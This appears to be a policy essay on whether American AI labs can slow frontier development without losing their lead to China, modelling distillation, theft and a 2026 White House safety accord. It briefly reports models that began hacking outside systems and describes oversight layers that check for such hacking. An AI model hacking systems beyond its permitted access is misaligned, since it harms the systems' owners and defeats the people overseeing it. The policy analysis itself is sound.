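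Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights, copying secret methods or distilling models. Frontier companies aren't on track to keep out a determined government, so he wants to use the time gained by pacing to improve their security. But pacing also makes a stolen model more valuable. If the leader gains 12 points a year on a capability index, a model stolen today will be 6 points behind the leader's newest model in six months. At half the speed, it will be only 3 points behind. Leaders that slow down before they improve security would therefore be especially exposed to theft. A thief would still need chips to run the model, so theft would reduce the American lead in models more than its lead in compute.

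Parrack also considers how the United States might lose its lead by accident. A leader that slows down on purpose can speed up again if it sees a follower pulling ahead. But it can't see the follower's unreleased models, and a follower that took the lead could use its own AI to speed up its research.

The capability gap between American and Chinese labs has moved up and down without a clear direction since early 2025, though it should be growing if American labs do research 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack's figures suggest. Chinese labs may be using their compute better than Parrack assumes, or they may be getting a lot from outside their own research. If their research is 1.9 times slower and they still keep pace, it provides about 53 percent of their progress, and the other 47 percent comes from elsewhere. This is a rough inference, but it suggests that copying greatly affects how safely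 a leader can slow down.

### The gap under a slowdown

When Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, everyone was moving at close to full speed. As tilmanr and Schaeffer argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), this doesn't tell a government how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down and China did not, which is what it needs to know about pacing.

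tilmanr, who writes under a pseudonym, and Joachim Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. Homegrown capabilities come from China's own compute, talent and data. US-derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, and the help that American models give Chinese developers with their work. If a large part of China's progress is derived from the United States, some of it should slow down when American companies do.

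Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead, Epoch AI's average gap between open and closed models in early 2026, and both sides gain 12 points a year. If the leader halves its speed to 6 points a year, a follower that depends entirely on its own work still gains 12. The gap then shrinks by 6 points a year, and the follower catches up in about 1.3 years (8 ÷ 6).

Now suppose half the follower's gains come from the leader, and that this half shrinks in proportion as the leader slows. The follower still gains 6 points a year from its own work, but only 3 from the leader, for a total of 9. It closes the gap by 3 points a year and catches up in about 2.7 years (8 ÷ 3).

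| Share of follower's gains derived from leader | Follower's points per year after the slowdown | Years until it catches up | Extra time the leader gets before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1.3 | 8 months |
| 25% | 10.5 | 1.8 | 11 months |
| 50% | 9 | 2.7 | 16 months |
| 75% | 7.5 | 5.3 | 32 months |

The last column is the time the slowdown adds for safety work. In 2.7 years at half speed, the leader makes the progress it would otherwise have made in 1.3 years, so it gains about 16 months. In general, the extra time is

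lead in months ÷ (1 − *d*)

where *d* is the share of the follower's gains that derives from the leader. How sharply the leader slows down doesn't matter. A leader that stopped completely would gain extra time twice as fast as one at half speed, but it would also lose its lead twice as fast. In this simple model, then, the officials who oppose a moratorium and Amodei, who wants only a slower pace, are really arguing about how much total delay the lead can cover.

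Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. An 8-month lead would allow one year if the follower gets a third of its gains from the leader, or two years if it gets two-thirds. With a 93-day lead, that share would have to be about three-quarters for even one extra year. If the gap grows to nine months, as Ahmed warns, the target would be easier to reach.

These figures are probably too optimistic for the leader. If the follower takes four months to copy an advance, it will spend the first four months of the slowdown copying work that the leader did at full speed, which shortens the 2.7 years to 2.3. Epoch AI's estimate that 8 points equaled a gap of four to six months also implies that the frontier was gaining 16 to 24 points a year rather than 12. At those rates, the follower would catch up in half to three-quarters of the time the table shows.

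The assumption that derived gains fall in proportion to the leader's speed fits distillation best, since a leader that improves slowly has fewer new skills to copy. It fits smuggled chips badly, because they work just as well after American companies slow down. A Chinese engineer who uses Claude to write code would also keep the help that Claude already gives. But a follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, which would delay its catching up.

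A leader that wants to slow down would gain more from blocking the copying than from relying on the follower's dependence on it. If the leader in the example halved its speed and also cut off everything the follower derived from it, both would gain 6 points a year and the lead would stay at 8. If it cut off only half of what the follower still derived from it at that speed, the follower would take 5.3 years to catch up. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to stop. It isn't easy for one company to stop alone, however. When Anthropic's safeguards obstructed Z.ai, it moved to another American developer's model, so American companies would have to tighten their defences together.

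Parrack's argument therefore also depends on how much rivals copy. An American lab that barely holds its lead at full speed can slow down without losing ground only if it also reduces copying. If copying stopped completely, the lab could, by his ratios, cut its research compute to about 29 percent of its original level and still hold its lead. The compute advantage gives companies room to slow down only when they can keep most of what they learn to themselves.

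### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and representatives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies building frontier models should set up. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks systems it shouldn't. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly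 to develop safety standards, and they left open the possibility of turning these measures into law.

The accord asks for outside evaluators, which covers part of Amodei's first step, and the companies will discuss common standards, which covers a little of the second. It doesn't limit how fast a company may advance or how much compute it may use for research, and no Chinese company signed it. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirement. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

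The signing also showed that the accord's supporters disagreed about whether more was needed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as settling the matter. Basu also notes a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, an internal team that finds problems isn't enough, so the accord's outside auditors and board committees matter most, though each company decides how much power to give them.

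### Guarding the lead or agreeing limits

A leader that wants to slow down without falling behind can try to keep its lead by guarding its models and restricting the follower's access to chips, or try to agree on limits with the follower. Amodei's plan includes both.

Guarding the lead doesn't require the follower's consent, so American companies and their government could start at once. But it gives the follower no reason to be careful, and a disaster at a Chinese company could harm Americans too. It also won't work forever. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China expects to catch up in chipmaking in about ten years.

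An agreed slowdown could last longer than a unilateral one. If both sides in the illustration cut their speed to 6 points a year, the lead would stay at 8 points for as long as both kept to the agreement. Both would have more time for safety work, and the leader would not have to use up its lead to get it.

The follower may refuse an agreement to slow down, because it would be agreeing to stay behind. The United States could offer something in return, such as looser chip controls, but that would reduce the compute advantage that gives it room to slow down. A follower whose chips the leader is restricting may also suspect that the leader only wants its own advantage. Qi quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as opposing "vicious competition" in AI and calling for open and inclusive development, but not as offering to slow down.

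Each side would also need to know whether the other was cheating. Suppose the follower secretly returned to full speed while the leader stayed at half speed. After six months, an independent follower would have gained 3 points on the leader, but one that derived half its gains from the leader would have gained only 1.5. A leader with an 8-point lead and good security therefore has more time to discover a breach, and can more easily risk an agreement.

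Some tools would serve both approaches. Astral Codex Ten describes tags that would let governments track where chips are and how they are used. Inspectors could use the tags to monitor a slowdown, and customs officers could use them to catch smugglers. Embedded evaluators could do similar work inside companies, though Chinese developers would have to let them in too. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, added that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

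The US and Chinese governments have started with a much smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up in September, a move Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help after an accident, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.
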